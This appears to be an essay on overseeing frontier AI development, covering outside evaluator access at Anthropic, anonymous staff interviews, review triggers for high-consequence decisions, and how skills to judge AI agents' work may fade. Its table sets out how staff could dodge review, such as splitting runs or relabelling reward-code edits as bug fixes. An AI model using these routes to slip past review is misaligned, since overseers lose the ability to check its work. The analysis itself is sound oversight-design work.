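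Anthropic has recently improved outsiders' access. When METR reviewed the February risk report, the company could have vetoed publication of the whole review but did not. By October, Anthropic had given six METR employees hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question any cuts, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. The company also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

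Model architecture is off limits to METR, so engineers might be unable to explain some pre-training decisions to it. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism. METR has proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff. These would help only if managers did not know who had taken part.

Anonymity is difficult in small teams. If only four people choose a company's pre-training data, a remark about that choice will point to one of them, even without a name. A rule that at least three people must mention a decision before the company is told about it would protect them, but it would also remove observations made by only one person, which may be the most valuable. It seems better to let the engineer decide what the company sees. An interviewer could let the engineer review each entry in the list first, as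 Field and colleagues let their participants review their quotations before publication.

The best arrangement is probably for outsiders to conduct the interviews and keep the transcripts, while an engineer from another team checks the technical terms in notes without names. The company would receive the list of decisions and the cues, but not the record of who said what. For decisions that outsiders may not hear about, the company would have to use its own interviewers, preferably ones who do not report to the managers responsible for those decisions.

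### Turning the list into review triggers

A list of high-consequence decisions changes little unless something happens when one of them comes up. A review trigger is an observable event that requires an extra step, such as approval by a second person or a hold of three working days. Turning a list entry into a trigger means replacing a description that engineers understand with a condition that a person or software can check.

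"Red lines" are limits that should prompt a strong response from companies or governments. A participant in Field and colleagues' study said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the risk it stands for. Review triggers have the same problem, and staff under pressure to move quickly will find the gaps. They may not feel dishonest doing so, since whether a change is an "experiment" or a "run" is often a matter of opinion. The examples here are invented.

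| Decision | Simple trigger | How staff could avoid it | Version that is harder to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up a run | A run uses more than a set amount of compute | Split it into two runs | Add up all runs that continue from the same checkpoint |
| Changing the reward signal | An engineer reports a change | Call it a bug fix | Software detects any edit to the reward code |
| Weakening the monitoring of agents | A permanent cut in coverage | Call it temporary, then renew it | Any cut that lasts more than a day, counting renewals |
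| Making a small update to a released model | A new version number | Change the system prompt instead | Replies to a fixed set of questions change by more than a set amount |

The last column relies on what a change does, not what staff call it. Staff could still avoid some reviews, so the company should also look for signs of this. Suppose it introduces a rule that runs of more than 1,000 chip-days need a review. The number of runs between 800 and 1,000 chip-days then rises from 22 to 38 a quarter, while the number between 1,000 and 1,200 falls from 20 to 4. Some teams may have found ways to use less compute, but the company should check whether others are splitting their runs to avoid review.

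Random checks would catch other cases. If 2% of the changes that skipped review should have been reviewed, checking 100 changes would find two on average, with about a 13% chance of finding none (0.98¹⁰⁰). Checking 200 would reduce that chance to about 2%.

Too many triggers would cause a different failure, in which overloaded reviewers start to approve cases without reading them. If the listed decisions come up 60 times a week and each review takes two hours, the company needs three full-time reviewers. The company would also face constant pressure to remove triggers, because AI agents work so much faster than people. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude's working sessions are already about 80% waiting for human input. It makes sense to keep human review for decisions that are hard to undo or whose mistakes are hard to notice, and to use automatic tests and easy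 rollback for the rest.

### When AI agents take over the work

The list will go out of date as models and tools change. If a quarter of the entries became obsolete every six months, about 42% would still be accurate after 18 months (0.75³). Repeating some of the interviews would reveal these changes and any new decisions, such as how much compute AI agents may use without approval.

A more serious problem is that fewer people will be able to answer the questions. The Decoder reports that one Anthropic employee told the company they hadn't written any code for about five months. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. An engineer who spent ten years learning to read training curves can still explain what worries her, but someone who joins next year and only reads agents' summaries may never learn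 to recognize the same warning signs.

Staff may also stop noticing that a decision exists. Chan and colleagues point out that people may not report gains from automating a task they no longer regard as part of their job. A list of decisions based on interviews could omit automated decisions for the same reason. If an agent now chooses which checkpoint to build on, no engineer will remember choosing it, and an interviewer who asks only about people's own decisions will conclude that there was no decision to record.

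Interviewers can partly make up for this by marking moments in the agents' logs when an agent might have acted differently, showing them to an experienced engineer, and asking what she would have checked. This works only while the company still employs people who know the answer, so it should interview them before agents take over the work completely. It could also record how many staff can explain each cue without help. If that number fell from five to one within a year, the company would need to train more people in that judgement before relying on an agent to make it, because soon nobody could tell whether the agent was right.
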